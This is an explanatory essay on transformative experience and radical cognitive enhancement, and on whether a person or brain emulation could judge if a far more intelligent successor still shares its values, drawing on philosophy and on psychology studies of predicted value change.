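# Transformative experience and judging a future self whose values one cannot yet grasp

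## Transformative experience, enhancement and the question of shared values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her standard example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives other examples, including religious conversion, war, bereavement and the gain or loss of a sense. Before such a change, a person is badly placed to judge their later self, because they lack that self's knowledge and may not share its concerns.

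In the most extreme version of this predicament, which is still hypothetical, a human being or a computer emulation of one becomes vastly more intelligent. Paul's work gives reasons to doubt that the original being could tell, even in principle, whether its successor still shared its values. Agnes Callard, another philosopher, holds that people can work rationally towards values they so far only partly grasp. If she is right, this doubt may have limits.

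### Paul's two kinds of transformation

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) starts from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul takes no position on that argument and makes the narrower point that Mary could not have worked out from her earlier experience what seeing red would be like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what it is like to have it and the person could not have learned this without having it.

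Because Mary does not know how red will look to her, she also does not know which emotions, beliefs and desires seeing it will cause. It might delight or frighten her, and she cannot imagine living with reactions she cannot predict. Even if someone reliable told her that she would feel joy, she would still not know what joy at the sight of red is like. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know, before she leaves, what seeing red will be worth to her.

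A footnote in the same paper matters for emulations. Jackson's Mary has a completed science, so she might be able to work out which brain states seeing red would cause in her and, arguably, which beliefs and desires would follow. Paul sets this possibility aside because no ordinary person facing a decision can predict their own future in this way. An emulation, whose whole workings are stored on a computer, might come closer to being able to.

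A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or point of view. Paul's best-known example is also epistemically transformative. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, someone receives a single, unrepeatable offer to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. It brings immortality, great strength and new senses, along with a need to drink blood (from cows and chickens) and stay out of the sun. The person's friends, who once had similar lives and views, have all accepted. They say "I'd never go back, even if I could," and add that a human could not understand why. The human cannot know what being a vampire is like, and cannot simply defer to the friends, because their preferences are now those of vampires.

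Either kind of transformation can happen without the other. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) described a traveller in Thailand who must choose between pineapple and durian for breakfast. Some people call durian ambrosia and others compare it to kissing a dead rat. The traveller has never tasted it, so they cannot choose by which taste they prefer. One mouthful would teach them what durian tastes like but leave the rest of their life as it was, so the transformation would be only epistemic. The reverse would happen if a programmer took an emulation that knew both chess and music well and had always lived for music, and altered it to live for chess instead. What it cared about most would change without its having any new kind of experience.

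Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) describes how this usually happens: the person discovers what the new experience is like, which gives them access to further information, which then reshapes their preferences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is an open empirical question whether the epistemic change has to come before the personal one or can happen alongside it. Some philosophers use the term more loosely than Paul does. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) covers changes that are epistemic "and/or" personal, many of them gradual and cumulative, and Arvan, in *Transformative Experiences*, notes the view that transformation comes in degrees. The looser usage suits enhancement, which need not happen all at once.

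Both parts of Paul's definition had precedents. In the 1980s, David Lewis wrote about what experience can teach that lessons cannot. His influence shows in a passage by Paul that appears in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, which describes how a new experience gives a person new abilities to imagine, recognise and model other experiences of its kind. In a 2006 paper on "big decisions", Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices that change the chooser's beliefs and desires so deeply that ordinary standards of rational choice no longer apply.

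### Enhancement and brain emulation

The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. A moderate enhancement raises an ability to a level within, or close to, what is now possible for human beings. A drug that gave an average person the memory of the best memorisers would be one. A radical enhancement takes an ability far beyond what is now possible, for example by letting someone follow in a minute an argument that would occupy a team of mathematicians for their whole careers. The boundary between the two is vague. Someone considering a moderate enhancement can usually find people who already have the ability and see how they live and what they care about, but someone considering the first radical enhancement would have nobody to observe.

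One imagined route to radical enhancement uses a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking and behaviour. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to do this. One is to gradually replace the brain's parts with computational ones. The other is to scan the brain, load the result into a computer and then improve the program. Some scanning methods would destroy the brain and others would leave it intact, so the successor might replace the original or live alongside it. The original could also be an unenhanced emulation, waiting to see what a cleverer version of itself will be like.

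None of this is close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre. The map presented in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) covers the brain and central nervous system of a fly.

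### Three questions about becoming someone else

Discussions of enhancement tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether choosing the change is rational, whether the resulting life would be good, and whether the resulting person shares the original person's values.

Most of the writing that applies Paul's work to enhancement concerns rational choice. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) argue that it may be impossible in principle to choose enhancement rationally. *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement* (2021) argues that choosing "massive" cognitive enhancement is never rational. If people decide by what the enhanced life would be like, they rely on something they cannot know, and if they decide by other outcomes, they leave out something that ought to count. Even if this argument is sound, it is about choosing, and the successor might still hold every value the original held.

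Whether the successor's life would be good is a separate question from whether it would share the original's values. In a story by Derek Parfit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family will one day inherit a fortune, and he suspects that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him, if that happens, as having ceased to exist. The rich man he fears becoming might be healthy, contented and fond of his wife, but hearing this would not comfort the young socialist. Conversely, a successor could keep every ideal of the original and be miserable, because it now perceives so much more that falls short of them.

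The young Russian speaks of ceasing to exist, which raises the question of survival. If a computer scans Dave's brain without destroying it, there are then two candidates for being Dave, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. He is unsure whether a person would survive a procedure that destroyed the brain and left only the digital version. We can consider the question about values without settling this one, because people survive large changes in their values all the time, and on the day of the scan DigiDave might agree with BioDave about everything and still be a different person.

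The rest of the discussion concerns the third question, about shared values. This question can matter even when no choice about the change remains. An original that lives beside its successor may have to decide whether to let the successor manage its money, bring up its children or speak for it in public. To decide, it needs to know what the successor cares about. Suppose the change is, in Paul's terms, epistemically transformative. The original then wants to know, without having gone through the change, whether it is also personally transformative.

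### What it is to share values

This question may not have a single answer, because "core preferences" is a loose phrase and two people can share values in at least three senses.

Suppose a woman who cares about animals eats no meat or shellfish, including oysters, but poisons the ants in her kitchen without a second thought. Her successor understands animal minds far better than any human does. It has discovered that oysters feel nothing and ants feel a great deal (these findings are invented), so it eats oysters and leaves the ants alone. If sharing values means reaching the same verdicts on cases, the two do not share values. Yet both care about animal suffering for its own sake, and not merely as a means to something else. Philosophers call something a person cares about in this way a final value. The woman and her successor agree completely on final values, but they have different beliefs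 about which animals suffer.

Two agents can also agree in their verdicts but differ in their final values. A successor might refuse meat as the woman does, and spare and poison the same creatures she would, only because it wants her friends to go on trusting it. She would notice no difference until a case came up in which it could be cruel without being found out. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a related distinction between an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour, and a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style and repeat their opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. Matching verdicts are therefore evidence of shared values, but that evidence is weakest for the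 kinds of case that nobody has tried.

The successor's final values might also have changed in a way the woman would respect. She has standards for revising her values, even if she has never written them down. For example, she would give up a concern that rested on a factual mistake, or one that she could not square with her firmest judgements about particular cases. Suppose the successor has followed those standards and now cares about animals carrying out their own projects as well as about their suffering, so that it would accept some extra suffering for the sake of a freer life. If she regards her concern for suffering as simply correct, she will probably say that the successor has not kept her values. If she thinks of her present values as her best attempt so far, she may say that it has, and even be glad of the change. It would be more worrying if the successor held exactly her current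 final values but no longer responded to any evidence against them, because the two might then disagree as soon as she next changed her mind.

Most people who ask whether a successor "still shares their values" probably have final values in mind, though these are probably not all they want it to share. Few people would want to be bound forever by the values they held at fifteen, and an original that insisted on identical final values would deny its successor the kind of growth it has very likely gone through itself.

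### What it is to assess them

"Assess" is also ambiguous. For example, a novelist whose book has been translated into Japanese, a language she cannot read, does not know what it is like to read the translation and does not understand its sentences. But she may have good reason to believe it is faithful, because several bilingual readers who do not know one another have told her so.

An original may relate to its successor's values in the same three ways. It might know what it is like to hold them, such as how it feels to look at an ants' nest with the successor's sort of concern. It might understand their content, so that it can say what the successor values, what the successor would count for or against an action, and how this applies to a new case. Or it might have good reason to believe that these values continue its own, whether or not it understands them. None of the three obviously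 requires the others. For example, a historian can describe exactly what a medieval hermit valued without feeling at all drawn to it.

Mary's case bears most directly on knowing what it is like. It counts against understanding the content only if the content cannot be grasped without the experience. That claim needs a separate argument and may be true of only some values. Mary's case counts against having good reason to believe only if every good reason depends on knowing what it is like or understanding the content, and the novelist's reason depends on neither. However, the novelist has an advantage over the original because there are bilingual readers. It is much less obvious who could vouch for a radically enhanced successor and also be intelligible to the original.

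The question divides into nine, because "share" and "assess" each have three senses, and the answer may differ for each combination. An original might have good reason to believe that its successor has the same final values as it does, yet have no idea what holding them is now like for the successor. It might also understand perfectly the standards by which the successor revises its values, yet be unable to predict any of the successor's verdicts.

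## Whether a large gain in intelligence would be a transformative experience

Doubts about the original's judgement rest largely on the example of Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and cannot know what red will mean to her until she sees it. Becoming much more intelligent may not resemble leaving that room. The successor may have the same senses as the original, live in the same town and know the same people. If the gain is not what Paul calls a transformative experience, Paul's work gives the original no special reason to doubt its own judgement, although the original may have other reasons.

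### The argument from missing information

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue from three premises that nobody could rationally choose certain enhancements.

Their first premise is that a choice is rational only if the person choosing considers enough substantial information. They imagine a game show contestant who wants to win as much money as possible and must pick one of two boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. The contestant knows all this, but none of it helps. If the host mentions that fluffier boxes are more likely to hold the big prize, the contestant has some substantial information. If he then adds that the purple box always holds it, the contestant has enough.

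The second premise is that, by definition, people cannot have this information before a transformative experience. Learning to swim is not transformative in this sense. Nobody knows what swimming is like before trying it, but anyone can watch swimmers, and few people who learn to swim become unable to identify with who they were before. The third premise is that some enhancements are transformative experiences or give rise to them.

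The second premise is true by definition, so whether the argument applies to intelligence depends on the third. Lyreskog and McKeown support it by distinguishing two kinds of gap in a person's knowledge. A gap is contingently unbridgeable if the person lacks information at the time, like a patient who has not yet spoken to the surgeon. It is radically unbridgeable if an unenhanced person is inherently unable to conceive of what the enhanced state would be like, whatever anyone tells them.

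Lyreskog and McKeown illustrate this with astronauts. Before the 1960s, nobody could say what it was like to see the Earth from space. Many astronauts have since described an "overview effect", a sense of connection with all of humankind that leaves some of them more determined to protect the planet. Buzz Aldrin, by contrast, came back from the Moon without any goal that seemed worth pursuing and struggled with alcoholism for years. Such reports have made later astronauts less uncertain about what to expect, but Lyreskog and McKeown think the experience transforms them no less. Like the first astronauts, people considering an extreme cognitive enhancement have no reports from others who have been through it, and even with such reports they might not be able to grasp what it would be like.

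However, astronauts gain a new sight. Someone who has never left the ground doesn't know what the experience is like, but can fully understand what it is to care more about protecting the Earth, or to lose one's sense of purpose. If enhancement were like spaceflight in this respect, an original could learn what its successor valued by asking it, provided the successor answered honestly.

Lyreskog and McKeown also point out that no human being has ever had an IQ of 500. They concede in a note that IQ is a crude measure, which only shows where a person lies in a normal distribution. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 500 is nearly 27 standard deviations above average, higher than anyone in any real population. It therefore just means "vastly cleverer than anyone", and we cannot infer from it what such a person could do. They take another comparison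 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks readers to imagine an enhanced human as far above us in cognitive sophistication as we are above beetles. But people can reason in general terms about things they cannot picture, such as a space with eleven dimensions, whereas a beetle, as far as anyone knows, cannot even wonder about people. We might therefore be less ignorant of the enhanced human than a beetle is of us.

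Lyreskog and McKeown do not think that most enhancements would be transformative, and their conclusion covers only choices that people make to get what they value most. Someone who wanted to explore unfamiliar states of mind, or to keep up with friends who had already enhanced themselves, might choose rationally without knowing what the result would be like. They also do not want to ban transformative enhancements, since people are free to become parents, which is transformative too. They would prefer that people considering such an enhancement have a network of others to help them decide.

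### Interviews about a better memory

Tubig and Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, reported early findings from interviews in which they asked people to imagine being enhanced. The interviewees all had a family history or genetic test result that indicated a risk of dementia, and each had a parent, sibling or child with dementia. Tubig and Klein thought that people who had watched someone's thinking decline might notice things about enhancement that others would miss.

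The interviewees watched short videos about hypothetical devices. For one, the "memory device", surgeons would implant electrodes that improved short-term memory by supplying the brain with small amounts of electricity. A user might remember a long grocery list without writing it down, or keep track of appointments without a calendar. The narrator asked viewers to suppose their memory became better than it had ever been, and perhaps better than that of anyone they knew.

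Most interviewees could give opinions about the ethics of enhancement in general, but people often hesitated when they had to say how they themselves would experience the change. One was enthusiastic about regaining the abilities they had at 20, but said of going any higher, "I have no idea what that would be like." Another found it "totally hard to imagine". To make sense of the devices, some asked for details, such as whether each day's memories would replace those of the day before. Others thought of hearing aids, pacemakers or the glasses in science-fiction films that identify whoever is approaching.

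Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have included too little about how memory works or how a better one would affect an ordinary day, and better materials might solve the problem. Alternatively, having an enhanced mind may be so unlike anything the interviewees had experienced that no amount of information would have been enough. Tubig and Klein find the second explanation plausible. They mention AJ, a woman with an extraordinary memory for her own past, who called it a burden, which few people would predict by imagining that they could remember a longer grocery list. She compared her memory to a film that never stops, and while talking to someone she might also be seeing the Friday in December 1982 when she started work at a shop.

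The findings are preliminary and qualitative. Tubig and Klein do not say how many people they interviewed or how many had this difficulty, and some of the remarks they quote come from an earlier study of therapeutic devices. The interviewees may also have had difficulty because they had only a few minutes to try. The memory device might be only a moderate enhancement in Agar's sense, in which case any real limit the interviewees reached would affect fairly ordinary improvements too. People can also find a state hard to imagine and still predict correctly how they would react to it, so a proper test would have to compare their predictions with what later happened to them.

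### Agar on superhuman chess

Agar claims that people have little interest in superhuman feats because they cannot imaginatively engage with them. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), a commentary on his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, explains his term "veridical engagement" as the ability to imagine, more or less accurately, performing an activity or being in a certain state.

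Agar's clearest example is chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An amateur cannot think anything like that, but can read Kasparov's notes on his own games and follow some of the reasoning, and Kasparov presumably once played at about the amateur's level. Agar concludes that human chess will always interest human spectators more than computer chess. He makes a similar point about a runner whose blood contains microscopic robots instead of haemoglobin, and who could therefore sprint for fifteen minutes or more. He accepts that engagement comes in degrees and that superhuman beings might find their new abilities thrilling, but he claims that these abilities have little intrinsic value for people as they are now.

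The commentary objects that Agar has explained what excites people, which may differ from what they have reason to want. Lyreskog and McKeown add that values differ, so someone might value a step into the unknown more than the things Agar wants to protect. The commentary also argues that the runner is easy to imagine, because anyone who has both sprinted and run for a long time can combine the two experiences. A greatly extended lifespan might also be just more of the same. But the commentary agrees with Agar about computer chess.

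It is right to treat the two cases differently, because the runner does a familiar thing for longer, whereas someone can picture themselves examining millions of chess positions without actually doing so. Even so, everyone who watches Deep Blue knows what its moves are for, because its designers built it to win at chess and each game has a result. People can know a system's goal without understanding how it works if they have another way to find out. The original may have no other way to learn the successor's values, because it's possible that nobody chose them and a life doesn't end in a win or loss as a chess game does.

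### How far imagination can reach

Tubig and Klein raise an objection to their own view: the experience of cognitive enhancement seems "wholly familiar". Everyone remembers things, solves problems and draws conclusions, and most people have at some point become better at these things. Greater intelligence might therefore be much easier for an unenhanced person to imagine than red was for Mary.

*What Imagination Teaches* (Kind 2018) gives this objection some support. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that people can learn what a new experience is like by adding to, taking away from and altering experiences they have already had, which she calls imaginative scaffolding. For example, someone who has loved their parents, friends and a dog might be able to work out what romantic love is like. Kind thinks imagining is a skill that improves with practice. The animal scientist Temple Grandin tested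 cattle-handling equipment in her head, with different breeds and in different weather, before anyone built it. Animal handlers doubted her designs even when they saw the plans, but the equipment worked as she had predicted. By contrast, Kind suspects that many people who find parental love unimaginable have hardly tried to imagine it.

Nomy Arpaly (2020), in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, also blames imagination, but is less hopeful about improving it. People often overlook details that would make sense to them if someone pointed them out. A rich American may know that crayons cost money and that schools do not give them away, for example, yet never realise that a poor child could fail a course for lack of them. People also often assume that others are like themselves, despite evidence to the contrary, as Arpaly did when she believed for decades that nobody could truly feel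 full after a salad.

Arpaly says that imagining a desire one lacks is particularly hard because desires affect what people notice. Arpaly loves owls and has noticed that "knowledge" contains the word "owl". Someone only imagining a love of owls would probably miss it. Similarly, an original could correctly identify one of its successor's concerns but miss what that concern would lead the successor to notice.

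Kind and Arpaly both allow exceptions. Kind accepts that Mary may be unable to imagine red, and that people may be unable to imagine having an electric or magnetic sense. But she suggests that colour experiences might have hidden parts, like the notes of a chord, which a trained musician can imagine without having heard them together. Arpaly exempts new senses because a person has no "dots" to connect. Paul has a reply to some of the other cases, which she gave when Elizabeth Harman argued that caring for a much younger sibling can teach someone about parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answered that parenthood might then not be transformative for that person. This reply preserves her definition but leaves open how many gains in intelligence would meet it.

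Small gains in intelligence are probably not transformative, at least for people who imagine well. Someone who can remember ten things on a grocery list has a good starting point for imagining thirty. AJ's memory is harder to imagine, but once she has described it, most people can see why it would be exhausting. The overlooked details Arpaly discusses are similar, in that people can understand them once they are pointed out. Greater speed may also be less of a problem than it seems. An emulation that is about to run a thousand times faster, but will otherwise think as it does now, might not realize that a friend's thirty-second answer will seem to last more than eight hours. It could work this out with simple arithmetic.

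Imagination is much less help when the gain in what a mind can understand is large. Kind illustrates how easily people underestimate a skill they lack with a street performer who can fold his whole body into a small glass box. But however long he practised, he could not fold himself into a matchbox. Suppose the successor can weigh ten thousand considerations in a single judgement. The original can imagine weighing ten, and can tell itself that the successor does the same with more, but this does not give it the other 9,990 considerations or the judgement they lead to. If it could imagine the successor's thinking accurately enough to reach the same conclusions, it could already think as well as the successor on that subject. Scaffolding must therefore fail at some point, although nobody can say exactly where, and it may fail sooner for some abilities than for others.

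### Missing an experience and missing an ability

Jackson's Mary understands the science of colour and lacks only the experience of seeing it, which one look at a tomato would supply. An original whose successor can follow in a minute a mathematical argument that would take the original a career could be in the opposite position. Following the argument might feel much like suddenly seeing why a simple proof works, a feeling the original has had many times, but the original cannot think the successor's thought. Showing it the argument would not supply what it lacks, because it could look at the pages all day and still not understand them.

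Time and written notes can make up for part of this inability. People check long proofs line by line without holding the whole proof in mind, and an original might check some of its successor's reasoning the same way. But the original might confirm every step without seeing why the argument as a whole mattered. It would be even worse off if the argument used concepts that the original could not learn, however much time it had.

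A large gain in intelligence would mainly involve abilities of this kind. We would say an operation had made someone much more intelligent if it let them understand things that nobody had understood before, even if their senses stayed the same, but not if it gave them a magnetic sense without changing their reasoning. New experiences would probably follow, as Tubig and Klein suggest, because a person who takes in more information and makes more connections may come to perceive the world differently. A large gain would therefore probably be epistemically transformative in Paul's sense, but the new experiences would be a side effect of the new abilities.

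An original that wants to judge its successor's values may not know what it is like to have them. This need not matter if the successor can explain them in terms the original understands, as the astronauts can. Mary, for example, can understand why people care about traffic lights and ripe fruit even though she has never seen red. But the explanation itself may be too difficult. If the successor cares about something because of an argument the original cannot follow, the original may be unable to understand either what the successor values or what it feels like to value it.

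### Whether greater intelligence must change final values

The successor might reason in ways that the original cannot follow and still care about the same things for their own sake. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that reason alone never gives anyone an aim, and that people use it to learn what the world is like and how to get what they want. If a woman who cares about her sister's happiness for its own sake became far more intelligent, she would probably get better at finding out what makes her sister happy, but her better reasoning would not require her to care about something else.

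Some advocates of enhancement also seem to assume that a person can be intelligent without having good values. Tubig and Klein note that Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want moral enhancement to accompany cognitive enhancement, partly because scientific progress could produce more dangerous weapons. Moral enhancement would be less necessary if becoming more intelligent automatically made people better. Lyreskog and McKeown quote someone with a diagnosis of psychopathy who reported feeling emotions at between zero and two out of ten, where most people feel them at seven or eight. This person understood that other people felt more strongly, but did not come to feel the same way as a result. This is a single interview, and it concerns emotions rather than final values, but it suggests that people can understand a concern without sharing it.

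However, some final values depend on beliefs that greater intelligence might overturn. A man who values honouring his ancestors' spirits for its own sake can hardly go on doing so in the same way once he is convinced that there are no spirits. Many final values are less vulnerable to changes in belief. It is hard to think of a discovery that would show the woman that her sister's happiness never existed.

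Greater intelligence might also reveal conflicts between a person's values. Someone may care about both treating people equally and rewarding effort, and seldom notice that the two conflict. A successor that saw the conflict in almost every decision would have to prioritize one value or find a way to combine them. The original person might have done the same if they had seen the conflict as often. If so, the successor has changed its final values but has arguably kept to the original's standards for revising them.

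Some philosophers believe that there are truths about what is worth caring about and that anyone who fully grasps them will be moved by them. If they are right, greater intelligence would tend to bring a person's values closer to these truths. Both beliefs are controversial, and the interview that Lyreskog and McKeown quote counts a little against the second. Even if both are correct, the successor's values would need to differ from the original person's only where the original's were mistaken.

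A large gain in intelligence seems more likely to change people's values by changing what they notice. Tubig and Klein ask whether enhanced people would still value, or even notice, the things they value now. Someone who could remember every detail of a conversation with a stranger for months might come to want different things from strangers. One of their interviewees mentioned *Flowers for Algernon*, the story of a man who becomes much more intelligent, and raised the possibility that enhancement might alienate people from others.

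Such a change can be hard to classify. For example, a successor that could see how every chess game would end might give up chess, much as adults give up noughts and crosses. If the original loved chess because it was difficult, the successor could keep that value and look for a harder game, but if the original loved chess itself, the successor has lost a final value. Losing interest in chess might not matter much, but the successor could lose interest in the company of old friends in the same way.

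None of these arguments shows that greater intelligence must change the final values of every possible mind. But the arguments from conflict and attention make some change likely in a mind that works like a human one, as a brain emulation would at first. Human values are often vague, and they depend on habits of attention that a large gain in intelligence would probably disturb. A programmer who tried to hold a particular value steady during the enhancement would have to know which parts of the emulation to leave alone, and a value such as loyalty to friends may depend on much of what the enhancement is meant to improve.

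## How well people foresee changes in their own values

If a large gain in intelligence would probably change some of a person's final values, that person might at least hope to predict which ones. People face a milder version of this task as their values change with age, and psychologists have tested how well they predict those changes.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some participants how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They then compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older, for example what 30-year-olds expected of their thirties with what 40-year-olds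 remembered of theirs. The older group consistently remembered more change than the younger group predicted. Quoidbach and colleagues called this effect the "end of history illusion" because people seem to believe that they have only recently become the person they will always be.

In one of the studies, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. They also rated the values either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The gap between remembered and predicted change was larger for values than for personality or for preferences such as favourite foods (regression coefficients of 0.46, 0.14 and 0.19 respectively). The gap was smaller among older people, but those over 50 still showed it.

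This method relies on the older group's memories, which may be wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using a separate American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They measured how closely each person's two sets of scores agreed, where a higher figure means less change. Agreement was 0.52 for the real change in the American survey, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the American survey used a different personality test from the study, and there was no similar check for values. Jarrett (2013) complained in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the values study did not address the problem of memory.

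Jarrett also pointed out that someone may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If a woman thinks she is as likely to become more outgoing as less, her best guess about her future score is her present one. Berreby, on the website Big Think, described a related objection by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg to the study of preferences, which asked people whether five things, including their favourite music and their best friend, would be the same in ten years. If each has a 30 per cent chance of changing, the best answer to each question is "the same", yet the chance that at least one will change is about 83 per cent. Someone who gives the best answer five times will therefore seem to expect no change.

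Quoidbach and colleagues had partial answers to both objections. They asked another 1,163 adults how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and again found that remembered change exceeded predicted change. In the preference study, participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. When Quoidbach and colleagues used the full scale, the gap remained, but its coefficient fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

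Some of the asymmetry may also be accurate. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but did not expect this to continue. This roughly matches long-term findings that these traits rise in youth and then level off.

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes of the illusion. People like to think well of themselves and feel that they know themselves, and the prospect of changing threatens both. They may also find it hard to imagine how they will change, and so conclude that they probably won't. The second cause would be a particular danger for an original. The people who told Tubig and Klein that they could not imagine having a much better memory at least noticed the difficulty, but an original that could not imagine any new values might assume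 it would keep its old ones.

### Following the same people over time

A better test is to record people's predictions and check them later. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did this with 155 American college students in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. In December 2013 the students rated their personalities and the importance of ten values, and predicted the ratings they would give a year later. The following December they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. A second study followed 203 graduating students from May to September 2016. These students also took a quiz and predicted their future scores on it.

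Across all these measures, the students changed more than they had predicted, with an effect size of 0.72 (psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). They also changed more than they later remembered (effect size 0.51). If people generally forget some of their past changes, comparing predictions with memories, as Quoidbach and colleagues did, may make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

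The students were especially bad at foreseeing declines. Molouki and colleagues had asked a separate group of 100 people about each value, and for nine of the ten values, people on average liked the idea of caring more and disliked the idea of caring less. The researchers therefore counted increases as improvements and decreases as declines. The students mostly predicted improvements, but about as many declined as improved. On one personality measure, those who declined fell by an average of 12 points out of 100, after predicting a rise of nearly 4. Those who improved rose by 13 points, after predicting a rise of about 8. Students whose values declined also made larger errors than those whose values improved. They had failed to foresee that they would care less about some things, which is probably the change someone would most want to know about in advance.

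However, some of the measured change may not have been real. Someone might rate honesty 8 out of 9 on Monday and 7 on Friday without caring about it any less. Nobody would predict a fluctuation like this, but it adds to the measured change when researchers count movement in either direction. The more reliable of the two personality questionnaires was the only measure that did not fit the general pattern, so unreliable answers may explain part of the students' apparent error on the others.

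Researchers have followed larger groups for longer, but they measured life satisfaction rather than values. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used data from 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. They compared predictions from the second occasion with ratings from the third and found that 38 per cent of people had correctly predicted the size of the change, 26 per cent had expected too much change and 36 per cent too little. They concluded that most people do not have the end of history illusion.

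In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed data from the same survey and concluded the opposite. They compared people's lives to the lifts in a skyscraper, which move constantly while their average height hardly changes. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) agreed that the average person's rating had moved further than predicted, by 0.97 points instead of 0.82, but thought direction mattered too. People in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected more improvement than they got, and people in their seventies had expected more decline.

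The two conclusions are compatible. Most people did not underestimate how much their satisfaction would change, but those who did outnumbered those who overestimated it. The average error was only about a seventh of a point. These results are weak evidence about values, because people can become far more satisfied with their lives while caring about the same things. The best evidence on values therefore still comes from Molouki and colleagues' students, although they were young and the studies lasted a year at most.

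### Changes that people do not count as changes

People might also predict a change correctly without seeing it as a change in who they are. Molouki and colleagues describe research by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), who found that people associate improvements in others, but not declines, with the person's "true self". For example, people tend to think that a selfish man's real character has emerged when he becomes generous, but they are less inclined to think so when a generous man becomes selfish.

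This may help explain a more recent finding. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought the five main personality traits changed less than almost anything else on the list. But data from 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may see successful self-improvement as uncovering who they could always have been, rather than as a change in personality. However, their participants were judging people in general, not predicting their own lives.

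An original that thinks in this way may confuse whether its successor shares its values with whether it approves of the successor's values. Suppose a man who has always been devout loses his faith. His devout sister might say he is no longer himself, while an atheist friend might say he has finally become himself. They could agree about everything he now cares about and disagree only about whether it is good. Similarly, an original that admired its successor's greater kindness might say they had the same values, even though the original had never cared about most of the creatures its successor was kind to.

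### Judging new experiences by familiar ones

People often judge something they have never tried by starting with the most similar thing they know. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) modelled this kind of reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a yellow grape. Someone who has eaten only red and green grapes can assume that a yellow one will not taste wildly different, and someone who has never eaten a grape can draw on what they know about other fruit. People can group experiences into kinds, and those kinds into broader ones, then use the nearest one they know to estimate what a new experience will be like and make an informed choice about it.

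The method depends on finding the right comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Sharadin's suggestion that people can learn about parenthood from its more ordinary parts, such as being short of sleep and money, which philosophy graduate students know well. A graduate student may know how exhaustion feels, but she cannot infer from this how much she will mind it when it is for the sake of her own child. To predict that, she would need to know how her priorities will change, and she may never have experienced a similar change.

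According to Daniel Villiger's 2024 review *Transformative Experience*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) combined earlier studies of how well people forecast their feelings and found that forecasts were no less accurate for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is some evidence against the idea that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to predict. But both kinds of forecast could still be poor, and these were forecasts of feelings rather than values. A man might correctly predict that fatherhood will make him happy without foreseeing that he will lose interest in politics.

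To test how well people foresee how parenthood will change their values, researchers would need to record their values and predictions before the first child and their values afterwards. They would also need to follow similar people who remained childless, because values change with age anyway. None of the studies above did this. Transformative experiences are generally hard to study because researchers cannot easily induce them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions psychedelic drugs as an exception, since people have reported epistemic and personal transformations after taking them in a laboratory.

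### A patient who could be asked in two states

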